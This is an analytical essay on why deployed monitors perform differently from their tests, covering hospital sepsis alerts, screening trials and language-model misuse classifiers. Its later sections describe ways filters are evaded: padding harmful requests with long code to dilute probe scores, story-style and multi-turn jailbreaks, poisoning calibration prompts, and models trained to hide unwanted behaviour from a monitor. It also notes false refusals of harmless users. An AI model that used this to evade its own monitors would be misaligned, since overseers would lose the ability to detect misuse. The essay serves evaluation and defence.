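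Hospitals often mute repeated alarms, which creates another unit of evaluation. Wong and colleagues found that muting a patient's alarms for eight hours after each alert greatly reduced the number of alarms but left the PPV low. In the Tufts data, muting lowered the AUROC per prediction from 0.62 to 0.53. Tuttle and colleagues suggest that early false alarms in patients who later developed sepsis silenced alarms that would have come closer to its onset.

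Published studies use different units of analysis. *Early warning score validation methodologies and performance metrics* (Fang, Lim and Balakrishnan, 2020) reviewed 48 tests of scores that warn of death, cardiac arrest or a move to intensive care. Of these, 34 measured performance per patient stay, 12 per set of measurements and two both ways. The review gives the example of a Google model with an AUROC of 0.93 to 0.94 for deaths in hospital and a British score with 0.89 to 0.90. These figures do not show which is better, because the Google team used its model once, at admission, while the British team tested every set of vital signs during the stay.

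For AI monitors too, prevalence depends on whether the unit is a user or a message. In 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users and 0.01% of messages showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. A filter with a sensitivity of 90% and a false positive rate of 0.05% for either unit would have a positive predictive value of 56% for users and 15% for messages.

But a filter that checks messages cannot keep the same false positive rate when someone counts users, because each user sends many messages. If a filter wrongly flags a share *p* of harmless messages, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in *n* messages is

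1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

In Gao's example, a 5% false positive rate becomes 40% over ten chances and 64% over twenty. At a false positive rate of 0.05% per message, a user who sends 100 harmless messages a week has a 4.9% chance of a false alarm that week. Among a million such users, the filter would flag about 49,000 who show no signs of psychosis or mania. Even if it also flagged all 700 users who do show signs, its PPV per user would be only 1.4%. In practice, errors are unlikely to be independent, since a novelist who writes about delusions may set off the filter repeatedly while most people never do. The true rate per user therefore lies between 0.05% and 5%.

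Counting single messages can miss risky conversations. OpenAI notes that signs of risk can be spread across messages and become clear only over time, so each message may look harmless on its own.

The best unit for measuring false alarms depends on what an alarm triggers. If the filter blocks a single answer, the false positive rate per message shows how often it blocks harmless answers. If a reviewer reads the whole conversation, the company needs the number of flagged conversations. If an alarm can lead to a suspended account, it needs the false positive rate per user.

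The same choice affects misses. Suppose someone sends five dangerous requests to a filter that catches 90% of them. There is a 41% chance that at least one gets through, which is the relevant figure if a single answer is enough to do harm. But if a single alarm is enough for the company to notice the account, the sender goes undetected only when all five get through, and the chance of that is one in 100,000. Both figures assume the filter's errors are independent, which is a poor assumption if an attacker has found a wording that gets past the filter.

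## What happens when people act on the output

In a silent trial, a sepsis score has no effect on the patient. Once staff can see the scores, they may give fluids, order tests or learn to ignore the alarm. Measured performance can therefore change when a monitor goes live, even if the patients, the data feed and the model stay the same.

### Correct warnings that look like false alarms

*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that warns when a patient with sepsis is likely to develop dangerously low blood pressure within six hours. A doctor who sees the warning gives fluids and hydrocortisone, a steroid. If the treatment works, the patient's blood pressure never falls, and the warning counts as a false alarm.

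Suppose a hospital has 1,000 patients, and 50 of them would develop low blood pressure without extra treatment. A monitor flags 100 patients, including 40 of those 50. Once the monitor is in use, staff treat everyone it flags and prevent 30 of the 40 cases.

| | Silent | Live |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, low blood pressure | 40 | 10 |
| Flagged, no low blood pressure | 60 | 90 |
| Not flagged, low blood pressure | 10 | 10 |
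| Not flagged, no low blood pressure | 890 | 890 |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 50% |
| PPV | 40% | 10% |
| AUROC | 0.87 | 0.70 |

The monitor flags the same patients and 30 of them are better off, but every measure of its performance is worse. If the treatment had prevented all 40 cases, sensitivity and PPV would be zero and the AUROC would be 0.45, slightly worse than guessing.

*Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* simulates this effect with a published hospital model. The researchers assumed that doctors would now treat some of the patients whom the model had flagged but who had gone untreated, and they changed some of those patients' bad outcomes to good ones. The AUROC fell substantially as treatment became more frequent and more effective. The simulation shows how large the effect can be, but it doesn't measure how often the effect occurs in real hospitals.

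In *Prognostic models will be victims of their own success, unless…* (2019), Lenert, Matheny and Walsh argue that the more a model and the treatment it prompts improve outcomes, the faster the model will appear to degrade. A hospital that looked only at the measures in the live column might switch off a monitor that was helping its patients.

Leaving the treated patients out of the analysis does not solve the problem, because untreated patients are mostly those with a low predicted risk, as *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2022) points out. In the example, only the 900 unflagged patients would remain, and their outcomes cannot show whether the alarms were right. *Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms* (2023) recommends adjusting for each patient's chance of treatment. One way is to give extra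 weight to high-risk patients who went untreated, so that they stand in for similar patients who were treated. This works only if some high-risk patients went untreated and the records contain whatever led doctors to treat the others. If staff trust the monitor so much that they treat everyone it flags, weighting cannot show how accurate it is.

### Retraining on changed outcomes

Economists discussed this problem long before hospitals used learned monitors. *Performative Prediction* (2023) recounts how Oskar Morgenstern argued that an authoritative economic forecast would change what people did and so invalidate itself. Traffic forecasts can also invalidate themselves if drivers avoid the roads predicted to be busy. In 2020 Perdomo, Zrnic, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt gave the problem its current name in machine learning, performative prediction.

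*Actions Have Consequences* (2026) writes the probability of a yes-or-no outcome as p(x, ŷ), where *x* stands for the inputs and *ŷ* for the monitor's output, 1 for an alarm and 0 for none. Ordinary tests assume that *ŷ* does not affect this probability. For the flagged patients in the example, an alarm lowers it from p(x, 0) = 40% to p(x, 1) = 10%.

Suppose the developer retrains the model on the live data. Only 10% of the flagged group developed low blood pressure, so the new model predicts a risk of 10%. If staff treat only patients with a predicted risk above 20%, they stop treating this group, and 40% of it develops low blood pressure. The next retraining raises the prediction to 40%, staff resume treatment, and the rate falls back to 10%, so the prediction is wrong after every retraining.

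If staff respond gradually, retraining may settle down. Say they treat the whole group at a predicted risk of 40%, half of it at 20%, and so on in proportion. With a predicted risk of *p*, the observed risk is then

0.4 − 0.75p

If the first prediction is 40%, successive retrainings give predictions of 10%, 33%, 16% and 28%, which eventually settle near 23%. They settle because a one-point change in the prediction changes the outcome by only 0.75 points. If it changed the outcome by more than one point, the swings would grow.

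A predicted risk of 23% is accurate, but staff then treat only 57% of the group. If they treated everyone, the risk would be 10%. In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, Perdomo (2025) proves that accurate predictions are always achievable, however they affect the outcome, but that they are often undesirable.

*AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (ACP Internist, 2023) describes a simulation of intensive care that used data from 130,000 admissions to test models predicting death and kidney injury. The model for deaths lost 9% to 39% of its specificity after a single retraining. When the hospital used both models at once, each reduced the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28%, because treating patients for one condition also changes the data for the other. The wide ranges suggest that the loss depends heavily on how staff respond.

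### Accuracy that rises as patients do worse

A model can also become more accurate because acting on its predictions harms patients. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, imagine a hospital that wants to give radiotherapy to fewer patients with end-stage cancer because of its side effects. A model predicts six-month survival from how fast a tumour grows, and the hospital gives radiotherapy only to patients with slow-growing tumours, who live longest. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withdraws it from the patients who benefit.

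Suppose half the patients have slow-growing tumours, and 70% of them survive six months with or without radiotherapy. Of the other half, 40% survive with it and 20% without. If the hospital treats everyone, 55% of all patients survive and the model's AUROC is 0.65. If it follows the model and stops treating the second group, overall survival falls to 45%, but the AUROC rises to 0.75 because the difference in survival between the two groups is larger.

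Retraining can make such a mistake permanent. Balcarcel and colleagues describe a model that predicts a 9% chance of survival for certain stem-cell transplant patients with failing lungs. Doctors offer ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, only to patients with a predicted chance of at least 10%. These patients therefore go without it and die, and the retrained model predicts a 0% chance of survival. Later improvements in ECMO could not change that prediction, because no such patient would receive it.

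van Amsterdam and colleagues worked out when a change in AUROC means benefit and when it means harm. Their proof covers a model with one yes-or-no input and a hospital that previously treated everyone or no one. If staff start to treat high-risk patients whom nobody treated before, a fall in AUROC means that the model helped and a rise means that it did harm. If the hospital used to treat everyone and now treats only high-risk patients, the reverse is true. Few hospitals meet these conditions, and an outdated model or a faulty data feed can also lower the AUROC. The researchers themselves would rather see a trial in which some staff, chosen at random, have access to the model.

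Successful alerts probably explain little of the first Epic sepsis model's poor results at Michigan, though they could contribute to results like these. The model flagged 843 (33%) of the 2,552 patients who had sepsis. For its true sensitivity to be 60%, the alerts would have had to prevent about 1,700 further cases, about twice as many as occurred among the patients it flagged.

Stable calibration is not a reliable sign of benefit either. The same paper proves that if a model is perfectly calibrated both before and after a hospital uses it to choose treatments, either the treatments did not change or the changes made no difference to the outcome. In the blood-pressure example, the model predicts 40% for a group in which 10% have the outcome, and the gap is due to the outcomes that treatment prevented. But the proof covers only treatment, so a perfectly calibrated model could still save staff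 time.

### Misses that nobody checks

Staff usually investigate alarms and learn whether they were right, but they may never find out about a dangerous case that the monitor missed. Suppose a language-model filter flags 60 of 100 harmful conversations. Reviewers read all the flagged ones and learn of two of the other 40 through complaints. The company then knows of 62 harmful conversations, so the filter's sensitivity appears to be 97% when it is actually 60%. If developers retrain the filter on these records and label all the others harmless, they train it to let through the 38 harmful conversations that nobody found. Reading a random sample of unflagged conversations would help expose the error.

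Even before a monitor exists, the true outcome may be checked in only some cases. Joshi and colleagues discuss models that detect structural heart disease from an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity. The diagnosis requires an echocardiogram, an ultrasound scan that costs about 20 times as much, so labels exist only for patients whose doctors ordered the scan. The disease is presumably more common among these patients than among everyone who has an ECG, so a PPV measured on them would overstate the PPV in wider screening.

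Breast cancer screening programmes can count misses because many missed cancers cause symptoms before the next screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial that followed about 106,000 Swedish women for two years. In one group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other, an AI system sent low-risk mammograms to one radiologist and high-risk ones to two, and marked suspicious areas. The table combines the trial's results with counts from ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026).

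| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Cancers found between screenings | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The rise in sensitivity was statistically significant, but the 12% fall in cancers between screenings was not. The 95% interval for that change runs from a fall of 35% to a rise of 18%. The researchers set out to show only that AI support was no more than 20% worse by this measure, and they succeeded.

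The AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer found afterwards. Random allocation should have given both groups about the same number of cancers, yet the AI group had 65 more in total. Some of that difference may be chance, and the rest were probably cancers that would otherwise have been found at a later screening or never caused trouble. Some women may benefit from earlier detection, but treating a cancer that would never have caused trouble only does harm. The higher sensitivity therefore does not show how many women benefited.

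ecancer's headline credits AI with fewer aggressive and advanced cancers, but this rests on small differences, such as 43 against 59 cancers of the more aggressive types, which Gommers and colleagues report only descriptively. The clearest benefit so far is to the radiologists, whose reading workload fell by 44% in the interim results.

### Alarms that staff ignore or trust too much

The mammography trial found better accuracy without clear evidence of better health. SCREEN, a trial of sepsis alerts, found possible evidence of fewer deaths with a very crude alarm. The alarm was a fixed rule, not a learned monitor. It went off when a patient had at least two of three signs: fast breathing, low blood pressure and an altered mental state.

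*Electronic early notification of sepsis in hospitalized ward patients* is the protocol for a trial of a sepsis alert on 45 wards in Saudi Arabia. The alert would be hidden from staff on all wards for the first two months. It would then become visible on another five wards every two months, in random order. Critical Care Reviews reports the results for 60,055 admissions. In-hospital deaths within 90 days were 3.2% with visible alerts and 3.1% with hidden ones, but after adjustment for ward and time period, the risk of death was 15% lower with visible alerts (95% interval 7% to 23%).

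An adjustment was necessary because the alerts became visible to staff as the pandemic grew. In the group with visible alerts, 11.8% of patients had covid-19 on admission, compared with 5.2% in the group with hidden alerts. The whole benefit depends on that adjustment being right. Sensible Medicine's *Sepsis screening decreases mortality* criticises the published paper for leaving the unadjusted difference out of its conclusions. The alerts may also have done harm, since new *C. difficile* infections, which antibiotics can bring on, were more common when staff could see the alerts.

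Nurses acknowledged the visible alerts for 73% of the patients who had one. Only 14% of those patients received intravenous fluids within 12 hours, though this was twice the share among patients with hidden alerts. Blood cultures were also more common among patients with visible alerts, at 60% compared with 50% for hidden alerts. Because a culture is part of the Sepsis-3 definition, extra cultures can raise measured accuracy by making more alarms count as correct, whereas successful treatment lowers it.

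The evidence that learned sepsis monitors save lives is weaker. The review *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* describes a randomised trial of a model with an AUROC of 0.93 in a Thai hospital. The share of septic patients who received antibiotics within an hour rose from 60% to 68%, but the median time to antibiotics fell only from 50 minutes to 46. The two studies in the review that linked sepsis alerts to fewer deaths were not randomised.

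One study tested TREWS, a learned monitor in use at five American hospitals. *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* reports that the death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower when staff acted on its alerts within three hours. But staff decided which alerts to act on, and patients whose alerts they left until later may have differed in other ways, such as being on busier wards. Results like this can change a lot when researchers add a comparison group. *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions* mentions a study in which deaths fell after a hospital introduced its tool, but with a comparison group the estimate was too imprecise to rule out no effect.

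A monitor's benefit to patients also depends on which alarms staff pass on. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* describes an emergency department where nurses received the alerts and told doctors about roughly 55% of them. If a monitor flags 60% of septic patients and nurses pass on 55% of alerts at random, doctors hear about 33% of septic patients. If the alerts nurses discard are mostly false alarms, doctors hear about nearly the full 60% and spend less time on false alarms.

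Over-trust is harder to see in the records. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* notes that when the staff's actions closely match a model's scores, the staff may be relying on the model sensibly or too much. A nurse who takes the absence of an alarm as proof that a patient is well may overlook signs that would have been obvious before the hospital had a monitor. More patients would then go untreated, even though the monitor's sensitivity had not changed.

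### Fraudsters, misusers and trained models

Fraudsters and people who misuse language models try to avoid detection, as malware authors do, and every blocked payment or refused request gives them a hint about what to change. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) treats such attacks as a form of performative prediction in which someone changes the input as little as possible to get a different result. After a successful attack, the danger is the same as before, but the monitor no longer detects it.

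A fall in alarms may mean that misuse has become rarer or harder to detect. Suppose a filter catches 90 of 100 dangerous requests a day. Half of the misusers then give up, and the others reword their requests so that the filter catches only 25 of 50. Alarms have fallen by 72%, but 25 dangerous requests now get through each day instead of 10. Tests before launch in which experts attack the filter can give some idea of how many reworded requests it will miss.

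Harmless users adapt too. A novelist whose questions about poisons keep getting refused may learn to phrase them differently, which lowers the false positive rate even though the filter hasn't improved. Some adaptation also changes the actual risk. Paying off a debt makes a loan applicant a safer borrower, but moving it to another card just before applying only improves their score.

Language models can adapt to a monitor through training, without any human attacker. If developers reward a model for setting off fewer alarms, it may stop the unwanted behaviour or continue it in a form the monitor does not detect. Both reduce the number of alarms, so the training signal does not favour stopping the behaviour over hiding it. Experiments have produced models that evade the monitor in this way, and the monitor is then least reliable for the model that developers trained with it.

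### Why a silent trial cannot measure these effects

In a silent trial, every outcome follows p(x, 0), the risk when nobody receives an alarm. The effect of an alarm is the difference between p(x, 0) and p(x, 1), the risk when someone does receive one, and a silent trial has no such cases. At Great Ormond Street, a children's hospital in London, researchers hid a model's predictions of length of stay for 1,052 admissions (*Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology*). This tested the model's accuracy more cleanly because the predictions couldn't influence the doctors, but it also meant the trial couldn't measure that influence.

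The wards with hidden alerts in SCREEN were in effect a silent trial. Data from these wards alone could have shown how many patients would trigger an alert and how many of those would die. The researchers needed to compare them with the wards where alerts were visible to learn that showing alerts doubled the use of fluids.

In a silent trial, staff decide whom to examine without seeing the monitor's scores, so the trial does not reveal whether they would use those scores to check people selectively. Cases missed by both staff and the ordinary tests still go uncounted, but the monitor does not affect which cases those are. Misusers also cannot adapt to a filter that runs silently, because it never blocks their requests.

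## Misuse classifiers for language models in testing and in use

A misuse classifier flags requests for help with serious harm, such as a cyberattack or a chemical weapon. Google and Anthropic have both published detailed tests of such classifiers. As in medicine, performance could fall sharply when the test cases differed from the training cases. The evidence from live use is narrower than in medicine because it covers only false alarms. No company seems to have published the share of real misuse that its classifier misses.

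### Google's probes for cyberattack requests

Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained activation probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks (*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, 2026). They expected live traffic to differ from the training data, so they made the test data differ from it too.

The training set was small, with 1,928 short attacks, 1,206 harmless prompts and 41 attacks spread over several turns of a conversation. Traffic from one Google product supplied harmless prompts for training, and traffic from another supplied them for validation and testing. None of the harmless validation prompts were about coding, while the ordinary prompts in the test set all were. Four kinds of test case did not appear in the training data at all:

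- long harmless prompts
- long attacks
- attacks disguised with publicly known jailbreaks
- attacks that another Gemini model had rewritten as stories.

The team made the long prompts by surrounding a short request with open-source code. The harmless ones averaged more than 900,000 tokens, the word fragments that a language model processes. The team discarded 1,711 of its 2,147 long attacks because the requests inside them also appeared in the training data. Keeping them would have made the test too easy, just as relatives of known malware do when an archive is split at random.

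The team chose each probe's threshold by minimising a weighted average of its error rates:

weighted error = Σ (w × error rate) / Σ w

The weight *w* was 50 for flagging ordinary prompts, 5 for missing attacks and 2 for flagging harmless questions about security. The validation set contained only ordinary prompts and short attacks, so only the first two weights affected the choice of threshold. Because their ratio was 10 to 1, lowering the threshold was worthwhile only if each extra percentage point of false positives removed more than 10 percentage points of misses.

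Because attacks are rare, these weights are less lenient towards attackers than they may seem. If 1 prompt in 10,000 is an attack, one missed attack counts as much as about 1,000 false alarms. The team first gave misses a weight of 1, which led to extremely high miss rates, and then raised it to 5. The published error rates therefore partly reflect a judgement about which mistakes matter.

### Why the probes missed long attacks

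An attention probe, one of the standard designs, missed 10% of short attacks and 88% of long ones. A simple linear probe missed 14% of short attacks and 99% of long ones. The miss rates rose because of how these probes combine the scores of individual tokens into one score for the whole prompt.

The linear probe averages the scores of all tokens. Suppose each token in a harmful request scores +1, each ordinary token scores −1, and the probe raises an alarm if the average is above zero. A harmful request of 100 tokens averages +1 on its own. If someone adds 900,000 tokens of ordinary code, the average falls to −0.9998 and the probe does not raise an alarm.

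An attention probe takes a weighted average, with weights that it learns in training. In simplified form, if token *j* has score *s* and weight *a*, the prompt's score is

Σ (aⱼ × sⱼ) / Σ aⱼ

If the probe gives harmful tokens 1,000 times the weight of ordinary ones, the same request scores +0.82 among 10,000 ordinary tokens, and the probe catches it. Among 900,000 ordinary tokens, the request scores −0.80 and the probe misses it, because the ordinary tokens together outweigh the harmful ones. A probe can therefore do well on all the prompts in its training set and fail on much longer prompts that contain the same attack.

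In the paper's results, the standard attention probe flagged none of the ordinary long prompts and missed nearly all of the long attacks. This contradicts a statement in the paper that attention probes flag too many long prompts.

Using the highest token score instead of an average would prevent this dilution, but it would make false alarms more likely on long prompts. If one ordinary token in a million gets a high score, a prompt of 1,000 tokens has a 0.1% chance of a false alarm and one of 900,000 tokens has a 59% chance. The team's preferred fix takes a weighted average over every run of 10 neighbouring tokens and uses the highest of those averages. Ordinary text elsewhere in the prompt cannot dilute this score, and a single high-scoring token has less influence on it.

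The table compares several designs with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a general-purpose language model that the researchers prompted to do the same job.

| Classifier | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Ordinary long prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, plain average | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention probe, highest token scores | 8.4% | 0.0% | 44.0% |
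| Attention probe, highest 10-token average | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with instructions | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% |

Training on long prompts worked about as well as changing the design, but it cost 22 times as much as training on short ones. The internal states for prompts of up to a million tokens did not fit in the processors' memory, so the software had to keep moving data in and out.

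The team also used AlphaEvolve, a Google system that uses a language model to rewrite a program repeatedly and keeps the best versions. After about 2,500 attempts, it produced a probe that missed 4.8% of long attacks and flagged 1.7% of ordinary long prompts. This is a weaker test of generalisation because AlphaEvolve's feedback included results on some long prompts.

Combining a probe with a language model also gave a lower weighted error than using either alone, although the margins of error overlapped. The probe classified the clear cases and passed the uncertain ones, less than a tenth of the total, to Gemini 2.5 Flash.

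None of the repairs solved the problem of disguised attacks. The preferred probe missed 42% of the attacks rewritten as stories and 26% of those spread over several turns, compared with 21% and 14% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. A company can also design repairs only for differences it has thought of. The researchers replaced the attention probe because they knew that long prompts were a problem, and they would have had no reason to do so if they had tested only short ones.

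The false alarm rate depended heavily on the kind of harmless prompt. The preferred probe flagged 0.7% of ordinary short coding prompts but 6.7% of harmless security questions, such as how a past breach happened. If 1 prompt in 10,000 is an attack and the rest are ordinary coding requests, only about one alarm in 78 would be correct at these error rates. For a product popular with security professionals, an even smaller share of alarms would be correct.

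### No published results from live use

The Gemini study simulates the shift from training to deployment. The researchers assembled all its test sets, and they made the long attacks by inserting a complete harmful request into existing open-source code. A real attacker might spread the harmful intent through the code, which could be harder to detect. The paper reports that its findings informed the probes now running in Gemini, but it gives no error rates from live traffic.

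Later work does not seem to provide the missing live results. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (Shire and Kim, November 2026) mentions the deployment but cites no live results. Its experiments concern a shift that the Gemini study left out, which occurs when a company replaces the model whose internal states a probe was trained on, as companies often do.

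Shire and Kim studied 16 updates of publicly available models. Before each update, they set a probe's threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then left both the probe and the threshold unchanged. The false positive rate at least doubled in 10 of 18 tests and fell by at least half in one. The largest rise was from 1.01% to 15.12%. The AUROC never changed by more than 0.0058, so a company that checked only the AUROC would have missed these changes in the false positive rate.

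This resembles the case of the German hospital where sepsis alerts rose while the AUROC stayed the same, but the cause is different. Here the prompts were identical before and after, and only the model that produced the internal states had changed. Google may well retrain its probes for each new model, which would avoid this form of the problem.

Resetting the threshold on stored harmless prompts brought the false positive rate back to its target in all nine tests in the first part of the study. But this works only if the stored prompts are harmless. If an attacker can replace 1% of them with harmful prompts that get the highest scores, those prompts account for the entire 1% that the threshold allows to be flagged. The new threshold then flagged at most 1.7% of harmful prompts.

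### A safety classifier that met shorter texts

A 2026 competition at PAN, a series of public tests of text-analysis software, shows a similar failure in the opposite direction. Entrants had to judge whether an AI system's written reasoning in response to a query was safe or unsafe. *Writerslogic at PAN 2026* (Condrey, 2026) describes one entrant's attempts.

The training texts were typically 8,000 to 12,000 characters long and in a single language. The test texts averaged 424 characters and covered more than 15 languages. The table gives the macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for the safe and unsafe classes.

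| Method | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|
| XLM-RoBERTa, a fine-tuned multilingual language model | 0.834 | 0.448 |
| Regression on word frequencies | 0.793 | 0.500 |
| Search for phrases of refusal | 0.624 | 0.350 |
| Decision trees on 28 features | 0.502 | 0.362 |

XLM-RoBERTa did no better than guessing on the test, which its validation score did not predict. It scored 0.834 in validation, on a measure where random guessing would score at most 0.5. The validation texts resembled the training texts, as they do in a random held-out split.

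The two best methods in validation were also the two best in the test, so the table does not support Condrey's claim that validation scores were inversely related to test scores. Validation ranked the methods roughly correctly but gave badly wrong estimates of how well any of them would work.

Condrey's final entry relied mostly on Claude Sonnet, a general-purpose language model, prompted with several sets of instructions. It scored 0.66 and came third of seven, while the winner scored 0.75. Prompted language models may handle unfamiliar text better because they were trained on a much wider range of text. But this is not guaranteed. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a smaller model in the Google study, missed 11% of short attacks and 55% of long ones.

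The result comes from one entrant, and the competition's test data differed sharply from its training data. A company would rarely train a filter on long texts in one language and then use it only on short texts in many languages. But a company whose chatbot gains users in new countries could face a milder version of the same shift.

### Anthropic's refusal rates

Anthropic is unusual in having published false-alarm figures from live traffic. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes its original classifiers. The team wrote a list of permitted and forbidden subjects, called a constitution, and had a language model generate example conversations about them. The team then fine-tuned classifiers on those examples to block requests and answers about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

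The early prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Anthropic's chat website, which made it useless as a product. An improved version covering the same weapons had a false positive rate of about 1.74%. A third version, which covered only chemical weapons, increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points, the figure Anthropic usually quotes. That increase amounts to about 19 extra refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations, and Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that it was not statistically significant.

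*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the successor, in which an activation probe checks every exchange with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and passes about 5.5% to a fine-tuned classifier that also reads the conversation. The system combines the two scores to make the final decision. In a shadow deployment from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, it flagged 0.05% of queries.

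Anthropic presents this as an 87% drop from the original 0.38%. The two figures are not comparable, because they differ in almost every respect.

| | 0.38% | 0.05% |
|---|---|---|
| What it counts | Extra refusals compared with the same model without filters | All queries that the filter flagged |
| Unit | Conversations | Queries |
| Data | 5,000 sampled conversations | A month of live traffic |
| Subject | Chemical weapons | All four kinds of weapon |
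| Protected model | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |

Cunningham and colleagues give a better comparison. They rebuilt the original design with a stricter threshold, and it refused 0.073% of production traffic. The 0.05% rate is about 32% lower than that, and 97% lower than the 1.74% for the older version that covered all four kinds of weapon. The size of the improvement therefore depends mostly on which older system, at which threshold, is the baseline.

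The 0.05% includes any dangerous queries that the filter correctly flagged, although Anthropic describes it as the refusal rate on harmless queries. Since these dangerous queries are rare, the true false positive rate is probably only slightly lower. The paper's main text describes the measurement as a shadow deployment, which blocks nothing, but according to an appendix, the compared rates come from the first week after deployment.

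These figures also allow a rough comparison between stored and live data. For the rebuilt original and one of the later designs, the team set thresholds that refused 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a public collection of people's chats with ChatGPT. On Anthropic's own traffic, the rebuilt original refused 0.073% and the later design 0.038%. False alarms were less common in live use than the stored data had suggested, the reverse of the usual pattern in medicine, probably because WildChat contains more borderline requests than Anthropic's traffic does. A company whose users ask more borderline questions could see more false alarms in live use than in testing.

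### Why misses are harder to measure

A company can estimate a filter's false positive rate from ordinary traffic because nearly all of it is harmless. If the filter flags 500 of a million messages, the company can be confident that the rate is at most about 0.05%, and it can read the 500 messages to check. The same traffic provides almost no information about misses. If 1 message in 10,000 is dangerous and the filter catches 90% of those, a reviewer would have to read about 100,000 unflagged messages to find one miss, and might not recognise it.

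Companies therefore estimate misses by paying experts to attack the filter, which is called red teaming. Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack the original prototype, and 183 took an active part. In an estimated total of more than 3,000 hours, nobody found a universal jailbreak, meaning a single method that obtained detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. However, this prototype also refused 44% of ordinary traffic. The 0.38% increase in refusals comes from a different system, so quoting it with the red-teaming result as the performance of one filter would be misleading.

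In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to attack a filter designed to block questions about chemical weapons. The company counted 339 serious participants and about 3,700 hours of effort. Four participants got through all eight questions, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

The later tests counted serious failures, in which an attack obtained substantial answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. Cunningham and colleagues compared four systems.

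| System | Attack attempts | Serious failures | Failures per million attempts | Refusals in live traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original design, rebuilt | 695,000 | 13 | 19 | 0.073% |
| One classifier reading questions and answers together | 226,000 | 2 | 9 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 569,000 | 5 | 9 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 5 | 0.050% |

The system with the probe had the lowest failure rate, but the evidence that it is better than the others is weak. At the original design's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced about 3.7 serious failures. If the attempts were independent, a system no better than the original would have a 12% chance of producing one or none. The evidence that the probe system is better than the one with a small and a larger classifier is weaker still, because the expected number of failures at that system's rate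 is only 1.7. In practice, the attempts are not independent, and the rewards and some of the questions changed between tests.

The refusal column shows that the new system refused more ordinary traffic than the two systems above it. Its clearest advantage was that it needed only about an eighth of the computing power of the more efficient of the two.

A miss rate is the share of dangerous requests from real misusers that get through. One failure per million attempts doesn't measure this, because the attempts include many failed drafts by people searching for one method that works. Nobody knows how many dangerous requests real misusers send or how skilled those misusers are.

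The tests could make the filter look better or worse than it is. In the public test, an automatic grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, and Anthropic left the filter unchanged throughout. Real misusers would have neither advantage, but they might have more time or stronger motives than someone working for a reward of up to $35,000. Cunningham and colleagues report that experts outside the reward programme found universal jailbreaks for the system with two classifiers, although participants in the programme had found none. The lack of a universal jailbreak against the newest system may therefore only reflect who has looked for one and how hard they tried.

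Testing a filter on stored attacks measures how often they succeed, but only for known kinds of attack. On a large set of generated jailbreaks, some using methods absent from the training data, the chemical-weapons version of the original filter reduced the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. Like tests on archived malware, such a test cannot show how attackers will adapt to the filter.

A filter can also miss requests because it is not running. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic's filters did not check any traffic from its human feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026. About 50,000 people had access to these platforms, where contractors talk to models and rate their answers. A setting meant for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging. No test of the classifier could have revealed this,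 and without logs it is hard to tell whether anyone misused their access.

Sharma and colleagues found a smaller fault of this kind during red teaming. An apparent universal jailbreak turned out to depend on a software error that let through up to 128 tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer. As with the failed data feed at Michigan, the fault was in the surrounding system and would not have appeared in a test on stored cases.

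### Figures for the late-2026 models

The companies' announcements in the second half of 2026 describe changes in false alarms but include little about misses. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that an August update reduced interventions on biology questions by about 85% in the company's tests. In these interventions, the system passes the question to a less capable model. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) adds that some users could see roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions, following complaints from developers.

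If the biology update let through no additional dangerous requests, at least 85% of the earlier interventions were false alarms, and the old filter's PPV was at most 15%. But a company could also cut interventions by 85% by raising the threshold, which would increase misses, so the percentage alone doesn't show whether the classifier improved or became more lenient. Companies face commercial pressure to be lenient because users complain about false alarms, while most misses go unnoticed.

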